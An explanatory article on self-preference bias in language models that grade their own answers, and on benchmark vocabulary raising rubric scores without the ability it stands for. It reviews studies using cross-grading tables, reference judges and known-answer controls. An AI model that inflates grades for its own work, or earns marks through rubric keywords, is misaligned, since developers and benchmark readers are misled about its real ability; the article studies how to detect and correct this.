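# Self-scoring bias in AI benchmarks and the effect of exposure to a benchmark's vocabulary

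## How a benchmark score is made and how it can be inflated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. Its score stands for an ability or trait, such as doing arithmetic or giving good medical advice, which psychologists who study testing call the construct. When each task has one right answer, a program can do the scoring. Many abilities that people now want to measure have no answer key, so a language model grades the answers. The score can be too high because the grading model is the tested model, or a close relative, and is biased towards its own answers. It can also be too high because the tested model has learned the words that earn marks without gaining the ability they stand for.

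### From question to score

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains automated grading with a question about which part of aircraft statisticians decided to reinforce during the Second World War. The correct answer is the areas with the fewest bullet holes, because aircraft hit there often failed to return. The paper's rubric runs from 1 for an off-topic answer to 10 for deep understanding. A reply that only names the areas earns about 3, while one that also gives the reason earns 9 or 10. A program that compared each reply with a stored answer would mark both correct, so a grader has to read the explanation to tell them apart.

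The rubric is the set of written criteria that the grader applies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a grader can check independently. The aircraft rubric yields one overall mark, while other benchmarks split the judgment into yes/no criteria. In the basic version described in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), the grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is the share of criteria met. Some benchmarks also weight the criteria or deduct points when an answer meets a criterion that describes a fault. With either kind of rubric, the benchmark's operators then average the scores over all the questions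 to get the number that appears in a comparison of models.

People used to do most of this grading. Models have taken over much of it because human grading is slow and expensive and the volume of evaluations has grown, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*. A model can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers. Program checks (running code against tests, or matching a known result) are still better where they work because they involve no judgment of style, but they can't grade an essay or a piece of advice.

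### An invented example

In this invented example, a research group wants to measure careful reasoning. Its members believe in "ledger theory", the idea that a careful reasoner treats an argument like a set of accounts. A claim that still lacks support is an "open debt", the best evidence against one's own view is a "counter-entry", and the confidence left at the end is a "closing balance". The group writes a few hundred everyday problems, each with a rubric of four criteria: the answer identifies the open debt, makes a counter-entry, states a closing balance, and ends with a recommendation that follows from its reasons.

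In one problem, a town puts up speed cameras after an unusually bad year for road accidents, and accidents fall by a fifth the next year. The question is whether the neighbouring town should buy cameras too.

One writer might give a good answer in plain English, pointing out that accidents tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever the town does, and recommending waiting for a second year's figures. Another might call the causal claim the "open debt", give "other factors" as the "counter-entry", declare a "closing balance" of moderate confidence and recommend a cautious trial. The second answer contains no insight into the accident figures and would fit almost any problem in the set. It still meets all four criteria if the rubric is read literally, while the plain answer might meet only one or two.

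A developer tests Model A, whose training data included many texts on ledger theory. Model A writes answers full of words like "debt" and "balance". To save money, the developer also has Model A grade these answers, which is called self-grading.

Model A can gain points without careful reasoning at two stages of scoring. The first is the comparison of its answer with the rubric. Model A learned the words in the criteria during training (vocabulary exposure), so its answer can earn marks for using them with little reasoning behind it. The second is the verdict, when Model A may pass its own answer but would have failed an equally good one from an unrelated model.

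Replacing the grader with a scrupulous person who has no stake in the result removes the favouritism, but the vocabulary points may well remain, because the rubric requires an open debt and the answer does contain something labelled as one. In that case the fault lies in how the group wrote the rubric. A grader can also be at fault by giving credit that the rubric doesn't call for, for example by passing a recommendation because the whole answer sounds expert, even though the recommendation doesn't follow from its reasons. This kind of credit, given for the right words when the substance is missing, is called a vocabulary halo.

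Part of the difficulty arose before the test was taken, because "careful" could reasonably mean checking one's premises, hedging, or looking for evidence that would change one's mind. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the phrase "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model settles on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. The imaginary research group did something similar by hand when it translated "careful" into ledger theory. A grading model could then narrow the meaning again, from "identifies a claim that lacks support" to "uses the phrase *open debt*".

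### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same answer the same score each time. Validity concerns whether the score measures the intended construct. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, as quoted in the textbook chapter *Validity*, define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a proposed interpretation of the scores. The same scores can therefore support one interpretation and not another. Model A's result might be a good measure of familiarity with ledger theory, but the developer wants to report it as a measure of careful reasoning.

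Having Model A regrade the answers won't expose the problem, because if it always passes answers that mention a closing balance, it will pass the same ones again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines a grader's dependability as how reproducible a score is when the same grader scores again, and describes this as "consistency, not correctness".

Statistics from a single round of grading can seem to measure a grader's reliability while missing mistakes it repeats. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) considers one model grading a batch of answers under one prompt. Its yes/no verdicts fill a grid with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, the Kuder–Richardson formula or KR-20, divides the variation in that grid into a part for the answers, a part for the criteria and a remainder.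 There is no part for the grader, because the same grader gives every verdict. If it repeats a mistake across several criteria of one answer, the mistake becomes part of the variation between answers and looks like a real difference in quality.

Zhu points out that repeated mistakes of this kind can raise the coefficient. This is a problem for the ledger benchmark because a vocabulary halo would tend to have that effect. An answer that sounds right gains on several criteria at once, so the criteria agree with one another more than they should, which makes the test look more consistent. To learn about the grader itself, Zhu says, an evaluator needs either answers with known correct verdicts or a design that varies the grader or its instructions.

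### The parts of a score

It helps to write the score as a sum:

observed score = quality + grader leniency + self-preference + vocabulary effect + noise

*Quality* is the score a grader would give the answers if they looked only at the construct and made no mistakes. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers approximate it with a reference judgment, which is a verdict from people, a program or a panel of models that they agree to treat as correct.

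*Leniency* is the grader's tendency to score every model high or low. Researchers on human grading usually call negative leniency *severity*. A lenient grader adds points to every model's answers, not just Model A's.

*Self-preference* is the part of a model's score for its own answers that neither their quality nor the model's general leniency explains. Pombal and colleagues note that a model that overrates its own answers may be lenient with all answers. A model that ranks its answers above its rivals' may also be right, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, require a reference score from an independent judge before they call anything bias. A model can also favour answers from its own family, meaning models from the same developer that share a lineage, such as the large and small versions of one release.

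The *vocabulary effect* is the number of points that would change if someone replaced the theory's terms with other wording and kept the reasoning the same. It is probably positive for Model A. It may be negative for a model that reasons well in plain English, because that model loses marks its reasoning deserved. Exposure to a theory can also improve a model's reasoning, and that gain counts as quality rather than as part of the vocabulary effect. For example, if all those texts taught Model A to look for unsupported claims, it would also do better on answers that never mention a debt.

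The rest is *noise*, which comes from randomness in how the model generates an answer, randomness in the verdict, and chance in which questions ended up in the test.

The sum is a simplification because it treats each part as a fixed number of points. A lenient grader may raise the scores of weak answers more than those of strong ones, which have less room to rise. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly account for this by modeling a grader's score as a multiple of the reference score, with a separate multiplier for each grader. They then add terms for the grader's general level, for answers the grader wrote, for answers written by another member of its family, and for the aspect of quality being assessed, plus an error term. The model of Dubois and colleagues similarly includes effects for the grader, the tested model, and each pairing of the two.

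Neither equation includes a variable for vocabulary. Suppose Model A uses more ledger terms than its rivals and, as a grader, gives credit for them. The analysis will count that extra credit as self-preference if the reference judges are indifferent to the terms, and as quality if the terms impress them too. Dubois and colleagues allow further predictors and use answer length as one, so an analyst could add a count of the theory's terms. That would help, although the count would include empty uses of a term along with apt ones.

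The two biases may also overlap. Model A learned ledger theory before it wrote or graded the answers, so its bias toward the theory's vocabulary could be part of its bias toward its own answers. Simply adding the two biases together would not account for this overlap. An analyst would need an extra term for their interaction, and an experiment that varies the grader and the wording separately.

A single self-graded score can't be separated into its parts, because it gives one equation with five unknowns. A reported 80 could come from answers that deserve 80 and a fair grader, from answers that deserve 60 with 20 points added by leniency, favouritism and vocabulary, or from answers that deserve 85 and a grader who is strict with everyone. More questions don't help much, because averaging reduces only the noise. The other errors shift the score in the same direction on question after question,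 so the developer gets a narrow margin of error around the wrong number.

Comparing two models removes at most part of the problem. If Model A grades both itself and a rival, subtracting one score from the other cancels its general leniency, but the difference still includes its self-preference and any gap between the two models' vocabulary effects. If each developer has its model grade itself, the leniency doesn't cancel either.

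### Older names and newer ones

Psychologists encountered most of these problems with human graders. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described a "halo" in ratings of army officers. Superiors told to judge physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately gave ratings that rose and fell together. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, defines the halo effect as the influence of a general attitude towards a person on ratings of specific abilities. It cites Thorndike's finding that one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets had a correlation of .51 between intelligence and physique. Some of that correlation could be real, since the same cadet may be both clever and fit. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation among a grader's sub-scores that goes beyond what real ability explains.

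In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had language-model graders judge one criterion at a time in the main runs, citing Thorndike's halo effect as one reason. Separate requests keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next. They do less to keep impressive vocabulary from raising the score, because the grader still reads those words each time it judges the answer.

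Another precursor is criterion contamination, psychologists' term for when a measure of performance picks up something other than performance. For instance, a supervisor's ratings of new employees can be contaminated if the supervisor has already seen their scores on the hiring test. Giving points for saying "closing balance" contaminates a measure of careful reasoning in much the same way.

Lumen Learning's *Foundational Concepts* describes method effects as the part of a test score that comes from how the tester measures the construct. Common-method bias occurs when two measures agree only because they share a method, as can happen when a person fills in two questionnaires about themselves in the same sitting. Self-grading is an extreme case, because the same model produces the answer and grades it.

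In machine learning, the grader is usually called a "judge" or an "autograder", and self-preference is also called "self-bias" or "self-enhancement bias". The vocabulary effect has no settled name. The UK AI Security Institute mentions graders' preferences for certain keywords. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), whose subtitle includes the term "rubric artifacts", examines whether the text of a rubric carries signals about the verdict independently of the answer. It connects this question to research on "shortcut learning", in which models rely on superficial cues instead of the intended meaning.

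"Contamination" is the term most likely to mislead a reader who moves between the two fields. Machine-learning researchers generally use it for test questions that have leaked into a model's training data. Model A may never have seen a question from the ledger benchmark, in which case it would pass a check for leaked questions but would still have learned which words to use.

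## Measuring a model's preference for its own answers

### The raw gap

The most direct way to look for self-preference is to have a model score its own answers and other models' answers, then take the difference between the scores. Several early studies did roughly this, according to the literature review by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. Two teams in 2023 counted how often a model scored its own answers higher, and Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used the difference between the scores.

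The weakness of this raw gap is that a better model ought to score itself higher. Suppose three models answer the ledger questions from the invented example, and each of them then grades all three sets of answers out of 100:

| | Graded by A | Graded by B | Graded by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by A | 76 | 75 | 65 |
| Answers by B | 60 | 71 | 55 |
| Answers by C | 50 | 55 | 51 |

Suppose the answers from models A, B and C deserve scores of 70, 60 and 50. A gives the deserved scores, B adds 5 points to every score, C subtracts 5, and each model also adds 6 points to its own answers. All three are therefore equally biased towards themselves. But the raw gap between a model's score for itself and its average score for the other two is 21 points for A, 6 for B and −9 for C. This makes A look heavily biased and C look biased against itself. The raw gap matches the true bias of 6 points only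 for B, because B's answers are exactly as good as the average of its rivals' answers.

According to Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues' 2023 work on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for testing chat models, compared win rates (the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins) from model graders with those from people. Zheng and colleagues treated it as evidence of bias when a model rated itself higher than people did. Comparing with human verdicts accounts for much of the difference in answer quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues object that the comparison leaves its assumptions unstated, in particular how a model's scores and a person's would relate if there were no bias. The scores may differ because one grader is more generous or prefers longer answers, regardless of who wrote them.

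### Grading every model with every model

An evaluator who has no human verdicts can still get a good deal further by using the whole table. A row's average shows how well one model's answers do across all the graders, and a column's average shows how generous one grader is. Removing both from a cell leaves the residual:

residual = cell − row mean − column mean + grand mean

The grand mean is added back because subtracting the row and column means removes the overall level twice. For A grading itself, the row mean is 72, the column mean is 62 and the grand mean is 62, so the residual is 76 − 72 − 62 + 62 = 4. The residual is also 4 for B grading itself (71 − 62 − 67 + 62) and for C grading itself (51 − 52 − 57 + 62). Every other cell has a residual of −2.

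The method correctly finds the same bias in all three models, but its estimate is 4 points instead of the 6 in the recipe, because the bias also raises the averages that each score is compared with. In a table of n models that all give themselves a bonus of b, the bonus raises each row mean, each column mean and the grand mean by b/n. The diagonal cell then keeps b − b/n − b/n + b/n = b(1 − 1/n). The estimate therefore misses a third of the bias with three models and an eleventh with eleven models.

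Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, built such a table for eleven vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their benchmark, Layered-VQA, has 300 questions about 93 pictures. Each picture is split into layers so the researchers could show it whole or in pieces. They presented the material in sixteen different ways and ran everything three times, which gave 158,400 conversations. Each model then graded all the conversations, for a total of 1.74 million verdicts. The graders were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a model's free-form reply agreed with it.

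All eleven diagonal residuals were positive. They averaged 2.6 points and ranged from 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the set. If the bonuses are additive, correcting for the shrinkage raises the average to about 2.9 points.

A typical model's preference for its own answers is small compared with the differences in leniency between graders. The most lenient grader passed 72.0% of replies and the strictest passed 40.4%, a gap about as wide as the one between the best and worst models. But the preference is hard to attribute to chance, because all eleven models would favor their own answers only about once in two thousand tries if each were equally likely to favor or disfavor them. Any self-preference is also a little surprising on a task that leaves so little room for taste.

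The 12.9 is harder to interpret. Sai Teja and colleagues conclude that self-grading raises the lowest-ranked models, but this conclusion seems to rest largely on one model. Ministral-3-8B, which has the smallest residual, had the second-lowest accuracy when the models saw the whole picture and question.

There is also a way to get a positive residual without any favouritism. Go back to the three-model table and take away every self-bonus. Then suppose that C can't tell good answers from bad and gives everyone 55:

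| | Graded by A | Graded by B | Graded by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers by A | 70 | 75 | 55 |
| Answers by B | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| Answers by C | 50 | 55 | 55 |

The diagonal residuals are now 3.3, 0 and 6.7. C's is the largest because the formula assumes that C spreads its scores as widely as the other graders do, and so predicts a lower score for C's own poor answers than C gave them. A weak model is often a weak grader too, so some of the 12.9 points may come from C giving good and bad answers similar scores.

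Eight of the eleven models belong to the Qwen series. If they score one another's answers too generously, the extra points raise the Qwen row means, where they look like ability, and the diagonal understates how much those models gain from favourable grading. A preference shared by all eleven graders would also be hidden in the row means.

### Comparing with a reference judgment

A reference judgment from outside the table removes some of this uncertainty. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed each grader a pair of answers, one of them its own, and asked which was better. They took the rate at which the grader preferred its own answers and subtracted the rate at which a reference panel preferred those same answers. The panel was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which were among the models they mainly tested. They call the result the DBG score,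 for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge.

One of their comparisons shows why the reference matters. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, giving itself a win rate of 52.3% when the panel gave it 54.5%. The Llama model gave it only 50.0%, so without the panel's figure, the difference between the two models' ratings would look like mild self-preference by one or both.

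The DBG score is based on a standard model of paired comparisons, in which δ is the difference in quality between the grader's answer and the rival answer, and b is the bonus the grader gives its own answer. The grader picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased grader would pick its own answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference between these two probabilities.

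Under this formula, the same bonus can produce very different DBG scores. With b = 1, a grader choosing between equally good answers picks its own 73% of the time instead of 50%. If its own answer is already much better (δ = 4), the bonus only raises the rate from 98.2% to 99.3%. A DBG score therefore depends on both the grader and the opponent, so comparing models that had different opponents can be misleading.

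This is also why it helps to test with pairs of equal quality, where a bonus has the most effect and any systematic preference is bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulated a biased grader whose answers were worse than, equal to or better than its rivals', and the bias was clear from the grader's scores alone only when quality was equal. Such pairs are hard to find because someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good. If that judgment tends to miss a real advantage of the grader's answers, the test will count the advantage as bias.

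Chen and colleagues compared their reference panel's choices with people's choices on 100 instructions, and the two agreed on 74. The overall win rates were closer than this suggests, at 66% from the panel and 63% from the people, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. But the three-point difference is still as large as many of the biases the method is supposed to detect.

Chen and colleagues' most prominent conclusion was that larger models are less biased and make better graders. They paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with the same Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct opponent on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the 14-billion version had 2.1. The 2.1 is too small to distinguish from an error in the reference, but the 41.7 is plainly too large for that and needs another explanation.

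Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings as the reference and fitted a regression instead of taking a difference. Their equation gives each grader its own multiplier, which the cross-grading matrix lacks, so a grader that barely distinguishes good answers from bad gets a multiplier near zero. In their illustration, a grader has a multiplier of 0.8 and a self-preference term of 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the grader gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

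They applied this to 5,364 answers that nine models wrote to 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each answer on up to six aspects, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the same nine models also graded the answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored itself significantly lower than predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families.

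These results depend on the human scores being accurate. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, so they would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, averaged only 0.28 (where 1 is perfect agreement). When reference scores contain random errors, a regression gives them too little weight, and the self-preference term can pick up some of the real difference in quality. A strong model then looks biased towards itself, and a weak one against itself. The contrast between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B fits this pattern, although the positive result for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to explain this way.

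### Tasks with a known answer

On mathematics or programming tasks, a program can check answers in place of the fallible reference. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues reran those tests with eleven graders and seven rival models, using maths problems (MATH-500), short Python exercises (MBPP-Plus) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU).

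Knowing the correct answers shows whether a grader's vote for itself is deserved or mistaken. The vote is deserved if the grader's answer is right and its rival's is wrong, and mistaken if the reverse is true. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured bias by how often a grader made this mistake. In the rerun on MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 67.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B gave its own only 18.7%.

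Roytburg and colleagues show how the two kinds of vote combine into an overall bias:

bias = (share of losses × votes for itself when it should lose) − (share of wins × votes against itself when it should win)

Suppose a model should win 70% of comparisons. When judging, it picks its own answer in half of the comparisons it should lose, and the other answer in a tenth of those it should win. Its bias is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08, so its measured win rate is 78% instead of 70%.

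A grader that picks winners by coin toss has no preference for its own answers, but this formula can still make it look biased. If its answers deserve to win 10% of the time, its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40, because it gives itself a win rate of 50%, which is 40 points too high. If its answers deserve to win 90% of the time, it appears biased against itself by 40 points. A DBG score of 41.7 for a very small model paired with a very large one is about what pure guessing would produce.

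Using known answers doesn't solve this problem, because a grader that wrongly prefers its own answer may be biased or may be unable to recognise the right one. A model that fails a question often can't recognise the right answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues looked for bias on the questions that the grader had failed, where it is least competent.

### The challenge from wrong answers by other models

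Roytburg and colleagues address this by adding a control. They use questions that the grader got wrong and the rival got right. They first ask the grader to choose between its own wrong answer and the rival's right one, then replace the grader's answer with another model's wrong answer and ask again. If the grader gives its own wrong answer a probability of 60% and the other model's wrong answer 52%, only the 8-point excess counts as self-preference. The other 52 points reflect poor grading that would have benefited any model.

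When several other models also failed the question, the researchers average over them. They present each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position, and test whether the average excess is greater than zero. For open-ended tasks, where no program can determine which answer is wrong, they have other language models judge the answers and look at cases where the grader's own answer was judged worse.

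They applied the control to 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier lines of work: the tests by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, the DBG experiments, the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues, and a reading-comprehension study by Mahbub and Feng (2025). They found that uncertain grading accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and that about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant.

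The paper and its publicity state the 89.6% figure differently. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* refers to 89.6% "of reported instances", which would mean that about one case in ten showed any real effect. The results table supports a different reading. With the news summaries left out, 89.6% is the plain average of the percentage reductions in the remaining fifty tests, each of one grader on one dataset. A test with 20 questions therefore counts as much as one with more than 2,000. In some tests the reduction is over 100%, because the grader favoured other models' wrong answers over its own.

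These choices have little effect on the result. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. In absolute terms, the graders gave their own wrong or inferior answers an average probability of about 39%, about 5 percentage points more than the control.

More importantly, the 89.6% is a percentage of all the votes that a grader cast for its own answer when that answer was worse. An impartial grader would also cast some of these votes by mistake. The result means that most such votes aren't evidence of self-preference. It doesn't mean that every published estimate of self-preference is ten times too high, because the regression and the cross-grading matrix start from different quantities and already remove part of the problem.

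"About half" likewise refers to tests of a grader on a dataset, not to individual questions. With the news summaries included, 28 of the 54 tests in the table remain significant at the 5% level. If there were no self-preference, about three would be significant by chance. So the challenge to the earlier work is serious, but the same data give fairly strong evidence that some self-preference is real.

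### What survives the control

The effect is clearest on MMLU, where seven of the eleven graders still favoured their own wrong answers. These included all five Qwen2.5 models, but Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess, at 23.3 points. Roytburg and colleagues found this surprising for a multiple-choice test and suggest that the models may have picked up stylistic preferences in training. On the maths problems, only two of the eleven graders kept a significant excess, both of them Qwen2.5 models.

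The Qwen2.5 results also reverse the earlier conclusion about size. The table gives the probability that each grader assigned to its own wrong or inferior answer, followed by the excess over the control in percentage points:

| Qwen2.5 size | MMLU: own answer | MMLU: excess | AlpacaEval: own answer | AlpacaEval: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | not tested | not tested | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | not tested | not tested | 48.7% | −0.4 |
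| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | not tested | not tested |

On AlpacaEval, the smallest model chose inferior answers half the time, whether they were its own or other models', so its DBG score of 41.7 looks like the result of guessing. The larger models made far fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a growing share of those mistakes was specific to their own answers. A developer who used the DBG score to pick an impartial grader would choose the 14B model over the 0.5B one. That is probably still the right choice because the 14B model grades much better, but it isn't less self-preferring.

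An excess of 10 or 20 points applies only to the comparisons a model should lose, so it raises the overall win rate by less. For example, if a model should win 70% of comparisons, an excess of 15 points on the other 30% adds 4.5 points to its win rate. That is the same order of magnitude as the average of 2.6 points in the Layered-VQA matrix, but the two studies used different models and kinds of grading, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

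Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning step by step before the verdict reduces self-preference, as Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had reported. With the control in place, the results were mixed. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B's excess fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but on the maths problems Qwen2.5-14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4. The two set-ups used quite different numbers of questions, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

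### Limits of the control

The control works only if the other model's wrong answer is as bad as the grader's own, and matching answers by whether they lost doesn't guarantee that. On an open-ended task, a strong model may lose narrowly to the rival while a weak model loses by a wide margin. A competent and impartial grader would then give the strong model's answer a higher probability. Since the strong model is also the grader, this difference would look like self-preference. It would also tend to grow with model size, as the excess does on AlpacaEval.

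A difference in quality can also look like a bias against a model's own answers. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured other models' losing summaries over their own by about 18 to 23 points, an apparently strong bias against themselves. But the models that stood in for GPT-4 (Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B) were all newer, so their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

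Roytburg and colleagues checked for this kind of mismatch in several ways. Across graders and datasets, a grader's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models standing in for it, so the matching seems to work reasonably well overall. Leaving out stand-ins from the grader's own family, which the grader might have favoured, changed the average excess by only about 0.3 points.

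A stricter check kept only the two stand-ins closest to the grader in overall accuracy. Averaged over the three program-checked datasets, the excess fell from 11.6 points to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, with a standard error as large as the estimate itself, and from 12.8 to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. Roytburg and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their main ones. The direction mostly agrees, but the effect for the larger models may well be smaller than the main table indicates.

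A grader without a significant result may still favour its own answers. Good models fail few maths problems, so some of the tests have very small samples. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on 29 problems and just missed the 5% significance threshold. The graders all date from 2025 or earlier, and the test covers only choices between two answers, not marks against a rubric.

The control does not make a self-graded score trustworthy either. A weak model that guesses will still give itself a win rate far above what its answers merit, which misleads readers of the benchmark whether the cause is favouritism or incompetence. The cause does matter for fixing the score. An unrelated grader would remove the favouritism, but if that grader were just as weak, the score would stay about as wrong.

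A model that works out option B on an exam question will tend to judge B correct no matter who chose it. If the other model wrongly answered D, the grader may prefer its own response because it gives B as the answer, rather than because the grader wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran another version in which they kept only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong answer as the grader, so that the responses differed only in their reasoning.

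In that version, again averaged over the program-checked datasets, Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B had 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B had 7.9, while the other eight graders had none. For some models, these averages don't match the main table, so their exact size is uncertain. Agreement with the conclusion can't fully explain the excess for those three graders, because both wrong responses reached the same conclusion and the grader still gave more credit to its own.

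## Why models favour their own answers

Agreement with an answer's conclusion can't be the only reason some graders favour their own work. Researchers have proposed that a grader recognises its own text, rewards familiar wording, or overlooks mistakes it would make itself. Another proposed cause applies only when the prompt names the answer's author.

### Recognising its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether changing how well models recognise their own writing also changes how much they prefer it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarised news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw its own summary of an article beside one by another model or a person. Separate prompts asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. The score on each question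 was the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the two summaries. "Recognition" here means only picking the right text and doesn't imply a sense of self.

With no extra training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training (fine-tuning) to identify their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Both models passed 90% accuracy, and across the fine-tuned versions self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Training on one dataset had a similar effect on the other.

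Graders slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models, so training probably did not improve the summaries. This makes it unlikely that the link runs the other way, with the models recognising their own summaries by their quality.

As controls, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to compare summaries by length, number of vowels or readability. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning didn't distort the result. But the finding could equally mean that any training of this kind moves both scores together. For example, fine-tuning on recognition made the models more confident. If a model already leaned slightly towards its own summaries on both questions, greater confidence would raise both scores.

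Two other controls provide little evidence about the cause of self-preference. A model that always answers "1" picks its own summary in exactly one of the two orders, so it scores 0.5 on both questions whatever the cause. A model that answers at random also averages 0.5.

The experiment had no independent judgement of which summary was better. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their evaluator baseline to the same news summaries, the two GPT graders' apparent self-preference disappeared, although the newer models in that comparison may explain part of the change. Panickssery and colleagues call their fine-tuning trend only initial evidence for a causal link, though nobody has shown the trend to be false.

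Pombal and colleagues tested recognition on tasks where a program could check which criteria an answer failed. They divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate for unrelated models' failed answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also asked nine open-weight graders (models whose parameters are public) whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with unit tests, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the graders recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't.

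The contrast is large, but a grader may claim a piece of code as its own because it looks good, and pass it for the same reason. The contrast was also much weaker on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas. The ratios there were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to tell apart.

Chen and colleagues found that graders gave more attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) to their own responses. They suggest that this may partly explain self-preference. The finding doesn't show whether recognition is responsible, because a grader might also give more attention to text that is merely familiar.

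### Familiar wording

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and usually choosing a likely one. Its own text therefore tends to look likely when the same model reads it back. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first word, p₂ the probability it gives to the second word after seeing the first, and so on. (Real models work with tokens, which may be parts of words.)

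Suppose a grader reads two short recommendations for the town that is considering speed cameras. In "Wait longer", it gives "Wait" a probability of 1/2 and "longer" a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is √16 = 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely words at each step. In "Defer purchase", the probabilities are 1/10 and 1/40, so the perplexity is √400 = 20. The advice is nearly the same, but a grader that rewards familiar wording would prefer "Wait longer", whoever wrote it.

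Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this effect in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models. They first measured self-preference in eight graders and found the most in GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. Some of this gap could arise without bias, because GPT-4 won about 88% of these comparisons and its few losses were probably narrow.

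Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model, for the six graders where this was possible. They sorted pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and compared the graders' choices with people's. Two Vicuna models, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four graders chose the lower-perplexity reply about as often whether or not the pair included their own reply. Several Llama models also favoured familiar replies more than people did, although the dataset contained none of their own. The researchers conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer text that is familiar to them.

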